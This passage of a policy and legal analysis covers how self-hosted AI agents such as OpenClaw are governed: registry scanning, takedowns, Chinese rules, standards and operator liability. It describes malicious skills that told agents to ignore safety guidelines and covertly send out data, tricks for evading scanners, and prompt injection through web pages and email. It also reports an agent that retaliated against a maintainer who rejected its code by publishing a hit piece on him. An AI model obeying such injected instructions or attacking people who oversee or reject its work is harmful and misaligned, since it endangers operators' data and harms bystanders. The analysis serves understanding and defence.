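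A skill registry can inspect every upload before anyone downloads it. ClawHub did little of this at first. In early 2026 Chang, Narajala and Habler, of the network equipment company Cisco, ran a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" in OpenClaw. The skill made the agent run a command that sent data to the skill author's server without the user noticing. The skill also included instructions to ignore the model's safety guidelines and run the command without asking. Cisco's scanner found nine problems and rated two as critical and five as high severity. Somebody had also manipulated the registry's ranking to put the skill first.

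Cisco had a scanner to promote, which it announced in the same article, but other security companies soon found many more cases. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reported 14 malicious skills uploaded within a month, including one that reached the registry's front page. Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills in early February. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender found about 17% of the skills it analysed to be malicious. The companies examined different sets of skills, so these figures do not show how fast the problem grew.

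ClawHub responded by checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and with ClawScan, which analyses the code. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that users could download between February and May. Their authors had got past the checks in several ways:

- Two skills for stock traders contained no malicious program. They sent the agent to a web page with a command that downloaded one. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other, although more than 300 earlier skills had used the same trick.
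- One skill hid its malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files.
- A supposed financial adviser fetched a list of about 60 products from its author's website each time someone used it, and recommended them through links that could earn the author a commission. The author could change the list at any time without uploading a new version of the skill.
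- Another skill made agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency so that its author could profit from launching a new coin.

The last two are hard for any scanner to catch, because a skill may legitimately fetch a list or make a payment. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them, and in June ClawHub added a scanner from NVIDIA. A legal duty to act on reports would add little to what ClawHub already does, because ClawHub's weakness is in finding malicious skills before someone else does.

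A law could instead require publishers to prove who they are. The EU has such a rule for traders who sell to consumers through online marketplaces, but it does not cover people who give skills away, and small marketplaces are exempt. Identity checks would deter thieves more than hobbyists, although some hobbyists would stop publishing. The checks would also leave some malicious code on operators' computers. Unit 42 describes early skills that created a scheduled task, and the task kept contacting the attacker even after the operator removed the skill.

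### Code hosts and the youtube-dl takedown

GitHub can remove a project and all the forks on its site, but it usually needs a legal reason. In the United States the most common one is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A copyright owner sends a notice that identifies an unauthorised copy, and a host that removes the copy promptly is protected from liability for it. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the copy after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner goes to court.

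In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America used this procedure against youtube-dl, a free program that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. The association argued that the program got around YouTube's technical protection, which a different part of the act forbids, and pointed to songs by Taylor Swift and Justin Timberlake that the developers had used as test cases. It didn't argue that the code was copied from anyone. GitHub disabled the project and a number of forks.

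Freedom of the Press Foundation noted at the time that reporters and archivists used youtube-dl, and that the code was still available from the project's own website. Other people reposted copies on GitHub and elsewhere. The takedown harmed development more than it limited access to the code, because volunteers lost the place where they discussed bugs and combined their changes.

The digital rights group EFF answered the association's claims on behalf of the maintainers in a letter to GitHub, *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020). It argued that youtube-dl reads YouTube's pages as a web browser does and breaks no protection. GitHub accepted this and restored the project about three weeks after removing it, according to The Next Web's *GitHub restores popular YouTube downloader three weeks after its takedown* (2020). GitHub also promised to have experts review such claims before removing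 code, and set up a $1 million fund for developers' legal defence.

The record companies later had more success against a smaller host. In 2023 a court in Hamburg ordered the German company Uberspace to take down youtube-dl's website, which linked to the code on GitHub. The code stayed online, and by then many users had moved to yt-dlp, a fork that other volunteers had started.

GitHub also removed code in August 2022 because the US Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash. It took down the project and suspended the accounts of the project's developers. It restored the code in September, after the Treasury explained that people were allowed to publish and discuss it.

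A copyright takedown notice would not work against OpenClaw, since its authors have licensed the code to everyone. A sanctions order could work for a time by stopping official releases and leaving thousands of contributors without a shared place to work on the code. But any developer could publish a copy on a host in another country within minutes.

### App stores and messaging apps

App stores can refuse to list an agent. During the 2026 clean-up in China, Huawei's store began to check whether apps that use generative AI had completed their filing and labelled their output, according to Merits & Tree. The checks affect companies that publish agent apps, but not a person who installs OpenClaw on a laptop and uses a phone only to message it.

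A messaging company can close the account through which an agent receives its instructions. On Telegram, operators normally register a bot account for the agent, so Telegram can tell that the account belongs to a program. Losing the account is inconvenient, but the operator can switch to another app. Large companies in China have more influence. CFR, the American think tank, points out that agents depend on payment, messaging and shopping apps, and that Tencent and Alibaba can supply all of these themselves. If both companies blocked an agent, it could still sort files but would find it hard to buy anything.

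### How fast Chinese platforms obeyed

In April 2026 five Chinese authorities issued rules on humanlike AI services, effective 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate human personality and ways of communicating to provide "sustained emotional interaction". Companies may not design such services to replace real relationships or make users dependent, and must take special care with children and old people. The rules do not cover customer service, workplace assistants or educational tools unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

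ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both let users create agents with a name, a fixed character and particular skills, such as a tutor or a companion. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao told users on 3 July that it would switch off its agents on 15 July. Qwen announced on 4 July that it would disable humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Both companies left less than two weeks between the announcement and the shutdown, though millions of people may use such apps.

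Neither company said it was acting because of the rules, and Doubao cited only "product function adjustments". The industry commentator Liu Dingding suggested in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) that the companies also wanted to spend less on features that earned little. Given the timing, the rules are still the most likely main reason.

The CAC's four-month clean-up campaign covered many more products. It targeted disinformation, harm to children and AI models without the required filing, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). In the first phase, the regulator dealt with about 14,000 products, including websites, apps and agents. It also shut down over 26,000 accounts, withdrew 1,300 AI products from sale and removed nine open-source datasets, according to MLex's *China removes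 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). A similar campaign in 2025 had dealt with over 3,500 products by June, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The increase may be partly because there were many more AI products to check.

Ma and Zhang also give a figure of more than 14,000, but they attribute it to Shanghai's internet regulator and describe all the products as agents. If both statements were right, Shanghai would account for nearly the whole national total, so one source has probably confused two counts. Their example is an agent on MiniMax's platform that helped people bet on sports.

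Neither the shutdowns nor the campaign is known to have stopped an agent running on a private person's own computer. The agents on Doubao and Qwen existed only on the companies' servers, and the campaign's published examples also come from platforms. The 26,000 accounts could include self-hosted agents that answered the public through social media, but the CAC has not published a breakdown. A Doubao user who missed a companion could describe the same character in OpenClaw's file for the agent's tone and connect OpenClaw to a model through an API. The rules on humanlike services would not obviously apply, because nobody would be offering a service to the public.

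### Open models, forks and the cost of leaving

Orders to intermediaries work best when operators have few alternatives, and forks give operators alternatives to the official framework. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) describes many projects that build on OpenClaw's code and others that imitate its design without using its code. An order to remove OpenClaw would have to cover all of them.

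Open-weight models weaken control over suppliers even when the operator doesn't run the model at home. Once the maker has published the weights, any cloud company in any country can offer the model through its own API. That company's customers have no account that the maker could close, and the company may apply weaker filters or none.

Openly available AI models are now capable enough to do serious work and cause serious harm. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, although the leading closed models remained ahead. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly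 ignored instructions.

The strongest open models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Someone who wants this level of ability has to use a company's servers, so there is still an intermediary, though it may be outside the jurisdiction of the operator's government.

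That may not last. ModelBest, a Beijing company that makes small models, estimates that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months, according to Merits & Tree. One 24-gigabyte card can hold roughly 40 billion parameters at four bits each, a seventieth of Kimi K3's total. At ModelBest's rate, a model as capable as Kimi K3 would fit on that card in about 21 months. ModelBest benefits if people believe its estimate, and small models may improve more slowly than it expects, but even at half that rate such a model would fit within four years.

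For now, most people use models hosted by companies because they cost less than running their own. China Briefing's *China's Agentic AI Boom* attributes much of OpenClaw's spread in China to fierce price competition between model suppliers. Caixin Global puts the cost of a task at about 7 cents, so the price of a $1,500 graphics card would pay for some 21,000 tasks, or 20 a day for almost three years. The company's model would also usually be better and need no maintenance by the user. Strict duties on suppliers would therefore affect most operators, except those who choose a local model for privacy or to avoid a supplier's refusals.

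### Will companies block lawful use?

Companies have good reason to block too much, because they may be fined or lose their licence if they wrongly allow something but usually lose only a customer if they wrongly block it. GitHub removed youtube-dl before anyone had shown that it broke the law, and EFF warned that the Recording Industry Association of America had set a dangerous precedent by stretching the takedown procedure to cover a tool with many lawful uses. Qwen and Doubao withdrew tutors and task assistants as well as companions, although China's new rules exclude educational and workplace tools that don't involve emotional interaction. Qwen's users also lost their past conversations.

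Suppliers may have commercial motives too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Tencent all sell their own agents. If a law required them to keep unsafe frameworks away from their models, they could use it to exclude a free competitor. Anthropic favoured its own products in April without such a law, but a safety duty would make such decisions harder to challenge. A duty to watch for harmful agents would also reduce privacy, because suppliers would have to examine other users' messages too.

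These objections are strongest against broad duties such as "prevent misuse of agents". They are weaker against a duty to ship safe default settings, which blocks nobody, or a duty to remove a skill after someone has shown that it steals passwords. Requiring companies to explain their decisions and allow appeals, as the Digital Services Act does for online platforms, also gives them some incentive to think before they block anyone. Small companies are exempt from the appeals procedure, so an operator whose skill ClawHub removed by mistake would still depend on ClawHub choosing to reconsider.

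A duty to act on complaints works only if people know where to complain. The recipient of an unwanted letter from an agent sees an email address, but not which cloud host or model supplier the agent uses. An identity code for agents could supply this information if the agent displayed it.

### Which companies remain in each setup

Governments have the most ways to regulate an agent when it runs on a hosting service. They can require the host to use secure images, keep logs, answer complaints and shut down particular servers, and the host can change the settings of thousands of agents at once. The operator can move to a foreign host, but someone who chose one-click installation is less likely than most to make the effort.

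In the API setup, the model supplier matters most. Its decisions affect operators within hours, as Anthropic's did in April and again in June, when the American export order required it to disable two models. However, a competitor, or another host if the model is open, may replace the supplier the same day.

In the fully local setup, duties on hosts and suppliers can only affect what the operator downloads next. But an agent that contacts other people still needs a mail service, a social network or a shop, and these companies can limit it without knowing that it is an agent. Google, for instance, lets a free Gmail account send to about 500 recipients a day, so an agent using one account would need about 20 days to email ten thousand people. Google could close the account long before then if recipients marked the first few hundred emails as spam.

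## Voluntary commitments, standards and security guidance

In 2026 companies signed pledges on AI agents, standards bodies wrote frameworks for them, and security agencies told users how to run them safely. None of this binds a person who runs an agent at home, and only the security advice is written for that person. OpenClaw's default settings probably affect private operators more than these measures do. Version 2.0, released in August, made several of those settings safer but still lets an agent run commands on its operator's computer without asking.

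### Chinese companies' pledges

Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter does not name the companies or describe what they promised. The AI Industry Alliance led the effort and later wrote the checklist for OpenClaw's users and suppliers. The alliance is close to the state. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) notes that a former vice-minister of industry chairs its strategic committee.

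In July the China Internet Association published a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports 31 initial signatories, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business.

Another pledge followed on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where 20 founding organisations issued a "Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led the group, which includes Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Some of the convention's eight measures, such as stronger security and better protection of users' data, could restrain agents. Others promote the industry, such as bringing agents into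 factories and connecting different companies' agents. The founders agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee their work, but the article mentions no tests, deadlines or penalties.

None of these reports names a private person or an open-source project as a signatory, although none gives a full list. The OpenClaw Foundation could sign a pledge about its official releases but could not make promises for everyone who has copied the code.

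A pledge can still have legal effects for the companies that sign it. In 2014 China's Supreme People's Court used an earlier pact from the China Internet Association as evidence of accepted business ethics when it ruled that the security company Qihoo 360 had competed unfairly with Tencent. A court could use the July pact in a similar way if one signatory sued another over data that an agent had taken. The pact would be much less useful to someone who received an unwanted letter from an agent running on a student's laptop.

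### Standards written for organisations

A technical standard describes an agreed way to build, test or manage something. Following it is usually optional unless a law, a contract or an important customer requires it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought. It recommends that they assess the risks and limit an agent's access in advance, make particular people responsible, test and monitor the agent, and give its users information and training. A private operator could adopt some of these measures, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent does something irreversible. The advice on dividing responsibility between teams is of little use to someone running an agent alone.

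The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. Through it, NIST supports industry-led standards, helps communities maintain open protocols for agents, and studies agent security and identity. The initiative is aimed mainly at companies, researchers and standards bodies, as is NIST's request for comments on identifying agents.

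The work on open protocols is the most likely to affect private operators, who use whatever protocols their software's developers build in. OpenClaw supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data. China is drafting an industry standard on MCP security, according to AI Safety in China. If OpenClaw's developers adopted a safer version of the protocol, operators would get it with an update, without needing to know about the standard.

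Most of China's standards for agents are voluntary too. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a report by TC260, the country's main standards committee for AI safety. The report identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. But in July the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard with basic security requirements for agent applications, according to the weekly digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The same month, China's internet regulator proposed an international initiative on common standards and safety measures for agents, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026).

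Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide products or services that fail a mandatory standard. A company that sells or hosts agents would have to comply. A person who only runs an agent does none of these things, but someone who gives away a fork might be providing a product. Much will depend on how the standard defines an agent application.

### Official advice to OpenClaw users

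On 5 February 2026 China's industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand its user, that plugins could be malicious, and that hidden instructions on a web page could make an agent leak data. It advised users to keep the agent's management port off the public internet, isolate the agent, avoid storing keys in plain text, and install extensions only from trusted sources.

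A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which added a warning that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. CNCERT has since written separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. The version for ordinary users is one of the few official documents about agents that a private operator could follow in full.

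TC260 tried to turn this advice into a more formal guide. On 31 March it published a draft for "OpenClaw-type" agents, which covered installation, configuration, use, removal and the choice of a cloud service, and it accepted public comments until 15 April. In June Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026) still listed the committee as processing the comments. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026) reports that by the end of July TC260 was consulting on another draft, about security when agents interact. Both are practice guides, which recommend measures without requiring them.

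European authorities also issued warnings. According to CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority advised against using OpenClaw on any system with sensitive data. Belgium's national cybersecurity centre told users to install a patch for a flaw that let an attacker take over an installation if its operator clicked one malicious link. The Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents in February, according to Merits & Tree, but wrote it for organisations that handle personal data.

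The Belgian advice was the easiest to follow because users only had to install one update. Someone who followed the Dutch advice literally could not let an agent read their email, which many people install OpenClaw to do. Data protection authorities would also find it hard to turn such advice into orders against private operators, since EU data protection law exempts purely personal activities.

### Did people follow the advice?

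The Chinese warnings reached many people. AI Safety in China reports that posts about the "lobster farming" manual got more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and that people forwarded a People's Daily article about CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times on WeChat. These figures don't measure how many people changed their settings in response.

Internet scans cannot settle the question either, because OpenClaw was spreading quickly at the same time. There is better evidence that organisations responded, such as the notices Chinese universities issued in March. But a university can check its own network, whereas nobody checks the home network of a student who has left for the summer.

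Research on earlier security problems suggests that private users often fail to act on warnings, even those addressed to them. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Orçun Çetin and colleagues studied 220 customers of an internet provider whose home devices were infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment. Emails alone had no measurable effect compared with sending nothing. When the provider restricted customers' connections and showed them instructions, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days.

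Professional administrators seem to respond better. After the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of networks that were still vulnerable. About 39.5% of those they contacted fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of a group they had not yet contacted.

A government could try something similar for agents by scanning for exposed installations and asking internet providers to contact the customers running them. It would be hard to justify restricting someone's connection just because they run a legal program with poor settings, but easier if an attacker had taken the program over. Looking for exposed or hijacked agents would not find a well-secured one that bothers strangers on its operator's instructions.

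### What OpenClaw 2.0 protects by default

The OpenClaw project can change settings for many private operators without their having to read anything. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes the August release as by far the largest in the project's history, with 933 contributors and more than 16,000 proposed code changes. The developers set out to make installation easier and improve the browser app, but the work grew to include security and nearly everything else.

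| Protection | Default in version 2.0 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Login for an agent that other computers can reach | Required | Does not protect against harmful text that the agent reads |
| Labelling text from websites and outside tools as untrusted | On | The model may still follow instructions in the text |
| Showing what an external plugin wants to access before installation | On | Plugins that were already enabled keep their access |
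| Running commands in a sandbox | Off | The operator has to set it up |
| Asking the operator before running a command | Off | The operator has to turn it on |
| Encrypting passwords and keys in the new secret store | Not encrypted | Anyone who can read the files can read the secrets |

The login requirement addresses a problem that internet scans had revealed and that governments had asked users to fix themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that setup now stops before changing anything if an installation would expose OpenClaw to a network without authentication. The developers may have made the change in response to official warnings or complaints from security researchers, or simply because it was a good idea.

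The limitations in the table come mostly from OpenClaw's own release notes, *v2026.8.1* (2026), which are unusually frank. For instance, they acknowledge that hostile material can still influence the model after the software has labelled it untrusted.

What matters most is the lack of a default sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that the standard sandbox has no network access and cannot change its own main file system. If a malicious email led the agent to run a command that uploads the operator's tax records, the command would fail in this sandbox. By default, though, the agent runs commands directly on the operator's machine without asking for approval.

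OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this choice as intentional, because the software is meant for one trusted operator or a team whose members trust one another. There are also practical reasons for it. An agent without network access cannot do many of the tasks people want, and an operator who has to approve fifty commands a day may soon approve them all without reading them.

But the same document tells operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and describes the typical failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". This is a good reason to limit the damage from the start, especially for beginners. In January, one of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for people who could not use a command line. Version 2.0 makes setup easier for those people by looking for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription and letting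 them finish the setup by chatting. The technology site The Register criticised the release for making installation easier without making the software secure by default. The summary of a later version, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), mentions new ways to find installed skills and make full backups, but no change to the sandbox.

A reasonable compromise would be to turn the sandbox on for new users and explain how to loosen it for a particular task. This would delay experienced operators by a few minutes.

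Safer defaults also take time to spread. OpenClaw introduced automatic updates in February but left them off by default, according to its *v2026.2.22* (2026). Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days, so an operator who updated by hand could quickly fall behind. Even after an update, existing sessions with no permission mode of their own keep the previous rules, so people who install OpenClaw for the first time benefit most.

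The foundation could measure this because its daily update check records which version each request comes from. It could publish the proportion of requests that come from versions with a particular protection. That would be better evidence than any government has about whether safety measures are spreading among private operators, although it would miss operators who have turned the check off and would not show who had changed the defaults.

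Most of the protections in version 2.0 are for the operator's machine, accounts and data. The project could also help strangers by adding a default instruction that the agent identify itself as an AI when it writes to them. Operators could delete the instruction, but many would probably leave it.

### Open-source maintainers' rules on agents

Agents have created work for volunteers who maintain other open-source projects. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, which a maintainer then has to read, and an agent can write proposals much faster than a person can review them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had a similar problem with their scheme for rewarding reports of security flaws. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reports that submissions rose to about eight times the normal rate and that none of the AI-generated ones were valid,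 whereas more than 15% of reports had been valid before. The project closed the scheme in February 2026.

Manita and Amari compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations. They scored each policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure of AI use, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and protection of maintainers' time, for a maximum of 30 points.

| Organisation | Score | Approach |
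|---|---|---|
| LLVM, which makes tools for building software | 20 | Contributors must be able to answer questions about their work; no autonomous agents |
| matplotlib, a library for drawing charts | 18 | No agents may interact with the project; possible ban and report to GitHub |
| OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud software | 18 | Mandatory labels for AI-generated and AI-assisted work |
| SymPy, a library for algebra | 12 | Contributors must understand AI-written code; no rule for autonomous agents |
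| Apache Software Foundation | 10 | Mostly licensing; labels recommended |
| Linux Foundation | 7 | Mostly licensing |

Only LLVM and matplotlib expressly address agents that act without a person approving each step. The other policies hold "the contributor" responsible, which works badly when nobody can tell who is behind an account. No policy limits how many proposals an account can submit, although a limit would be a simple way to protect maintainers' time without having to prove that the sender was an agent.

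matplotlib is the only one of the six known to have enforced its policy against an autonomous agent, when it rejected an OpenClaw agent's code in February. SymPy's maintainers also turned the agent away, but their written policy did not cover it. Manita proposed an amendment, which the project had closed without adopting it by May. His part in that dispute is a reason for some caution about SymPy's score, and the study did not use independent coders. The total scores also combine different aims. The Linux Foundation's advice on copyright may be perfectly good at protecting projects from lawsuits even though it does nothing about a flood of bad proposals.

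OpenClaw's contribution guide was more welcoming, inviting AI-written changes and asking people to label them. This is consistent with how its developers work, and the project has far more reviewers than a small library does.

Manita and Amari argue that laws and standards on AI concentrate on providers and deployers and largely ignore the people who have to deal with an agent's output. Maintainers' rules fill part of this gap because they protect these people rather than the operator. Maintainers can close a proposal or block an account without identifying the person behind it. But they have to notice that they are dealing with an agent, and they may sometimes reject a person whose writing looks artificial. A blocked operator can also open another account.

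### Voluntary measures in the three setups

Pledges and standards influence hosted agents most, because the companies that sign the pledges and use the standards also run the servers. The July data pact, for example, covers four of the Chinese companies that host OpenClaw or a product based on it. A host can also turn on a sandbox for every new customer, regardless of the default in the official version. If China completes its mandatory standard, hosts will probably have to meet it.

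In the API setup, the operator installs the framework, so OpenClaw's defaults matter more. The model supplier may have promised to handle personal data carefully, but it cannot sandbox an agent on the operator's laptop. Safer defaults can help even operators who don't read official advice, provided they update OpenClaw.

A fork in the fully local setup starts with the defaults OpenClaw had when the fork's author copied the code. The operator gets later improvements only if the fork's author adds them and the operator installs the new version. No company has made any promises about how the agent runs, and no authority would know whether the operator had followed CNCERT's advice. The matplotlib ban applies equally to this agent and a hosted one, because a maintainer can close a proposal without knowing where the model runs.

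## Liability of operators and authors after harm

A person harmed by an agent can sue its operator under laws much older than AI, even if no one had registered or monitored the agent. But the victim has to find the operator and usually has to prove that the operator was at fault. Authors who give their code away face less legal risk, and the EU's new product liability rules exclude most of them. Courts in the Netherlands and the United States have nevertheless convicted two developers of the cryptocurrency tool Tornado Cash, whose involvement went beyond publishing code.

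### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

On 9 February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library. The proposal responded to an issue about a minor speed improvement, labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, had written up the issue so that a beginner could learn from fixing it. He closed the proposal on 11 February because the project does not accept code from autonomous agents.

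An OpenClaw agent was running the account. Manita and Amari recount that it replied with a link to its blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of protecting a little fiefdom. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute with Shambaugh quotations that AI had fabricated. It withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication.

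The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026) quotes from the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication and, according to The Decoder, apologised. But the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

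Shambaugh thought that a person might have told the agent to retaliate, or that the behavior might have emerged from the file that defines the agent's personality, which OpenClaw lets the agent rewrite. He thought it made little difference which was true, since either way one person could now harass thousands. But a court's decision could depend heavily on it, because many laws consider what the operator intended or knew. The operator's statement would not settle the question. Read literally, one sentence means that the operator told the agent what to say, but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".

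### Finding the operator

The operator's name has not become public, and nobody is known to have sued. Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant, as the American record companies did, and asked a judge to order GitHub to disclose what it knew about the account. Many American courts require some evidence that the claim is sound before they order disclosure, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech.

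GitHub might have had only an email address and some IP addresses, which a careful operator can disguise. A model supplier usually has payment details as well, but this operator had switched between several suppliers so that none could see everything the agent did, and an outsider would not have known which to ask. A determined claimant with a good lawyer might still have got a name, but the search would have cost a lot of money, with no assurance that the operator could pay damages. An identity code that led to the operator would make this search much cheaper.

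### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation is the obvious claim after an attack like this one. In American law, the claimant must generally show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to other people, was at fault and harmed their reputation. Much of the post would fail this test, because a court cannot establish whether someone guards a "fiefdom". A false factual claim by an agent, such as that a maintainer had taken bribes, could meet it.

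A public figure must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. An operator who never read the post did not know what was in it. Most private people need only prove negligence, and failing to read what one's agent publishes is fairly good evidence of that. Shambaugh was little known before the attack, so a court would probably have applied the negligence standard. English law is harder on publishers because, although the claimant has to show serious harm to his reputation, the defendant has to prove that the statement was true or rely on another defence.

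In May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, faced accusations of embezzlement. The judge ruled for the company partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and OpenAI had warned users about errors. An operator whose agent publishes publicly online without such a warning has a weaker defence.

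Negligence can also be a claim in its own right, for instance if an agent deletes a colleague's files. The claimant must prove that the operator owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that an agent with access to a shared folder has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of destroying work worth $20,000. The expected loss is $20 a month, so an operator who could prevent it with a $5 backup should have bought the backup. The difficulty with agents is that nobody has good figures for P, and the figure changes with each new model and skill.

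A claimant could still cite the advice in OpenClaw's own documentation that operators should assume someone can manipulate the model. That advice makes it hard for an operator to argue that a hijacking was unforeseeable. In the matplotlib case, the operator had isolated the agent on a virtual machine with its own accounts. This was a sensible way to protect the operator's data, but it did not protect the people the agent wrote to.

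To prove causation, a claimant doesn't need to explain why the model wrote the attack if he can show that an ordinary precaution would have prevented the harm. No expert could reliably give that explanation, since the same instructions might produce a different post the next time. But an operator who read each post before publication could have stopped the attack.

In negligence cases, however, courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses that do not follow from an injury or damaged property. If an agent places and then cancels a hundred orders, the shop might do better to rely on contract law. In nearly every American state, software can make a binding contract for its user even if nobody reviewed what it did.

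Operators may not be able to avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was to blame.

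Computer misuse laws are less useful against careless operators because they mostly require intent. The main American statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The matplotlib agent proposed code and published a blog, which anyone with a GitHub account is authorised to do. If an agent guessed a password during a legitimate task, prosecutors would have to show that its operator intended the unauthorised access, and a general instruction to be resourceful would hardly prove that.

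It can be unclear whether an agent's access is authorised, even when the user has given it a password. Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of a browser agent that shopped through customers' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling, distinguishing the customers' permission from Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the ruling on hold. If Amazon's argument prevails, a shop could tell an operator to keep an agent out and treat further visits as unauthorised.

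Under all these laws, an operator's position gets worse once someone complains. The operator of the matplotlib agent would have difficulty explaining six more days of operation after 11 February as an accident, regardless of what they knew that day.

### When the GDPR applies to a private operator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". A student in Lyon who uses an agent to sort her mail is therefore exempt, even though the mail contains other people's data, but the company whose model processes it is not.

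The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the household exemption in data protection law narrowly. In 2003 it ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a home page and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The exemption did not cover her page because anyone on the internet could read it. In 2014 the court held that a Czech homeowner's security camera was not exempt because it filmed the street. An operator whose agent publishes a blog post about a named person would very likely fall outside the exemption, even if the agent is a hobby. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an operator whose agent writes to individual strangers.

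Outside the exemption, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is a controller under the GDPR. An operator who tells an agent to blog about its dealings with other developers has probably made that decision, even if the operator didn't choose the words. A controller needs a legal basis, must keep the data accurate and may have to delete them on request. The victim can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The victim must prove the violation and the damage, but a controller can escape liability only by proving that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage. This makes the GDPR one of the better tools against an operator in Europe.

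Operators can rely on the GDPR's protections for journalism and free expression, which may cover some blog posts. The GDPR also does not reach every private person outside the EU. It applies to them mainly when they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, and an American who publishes one post about a European has not necessarily done either.

### Fault in the Chinese court's opinion

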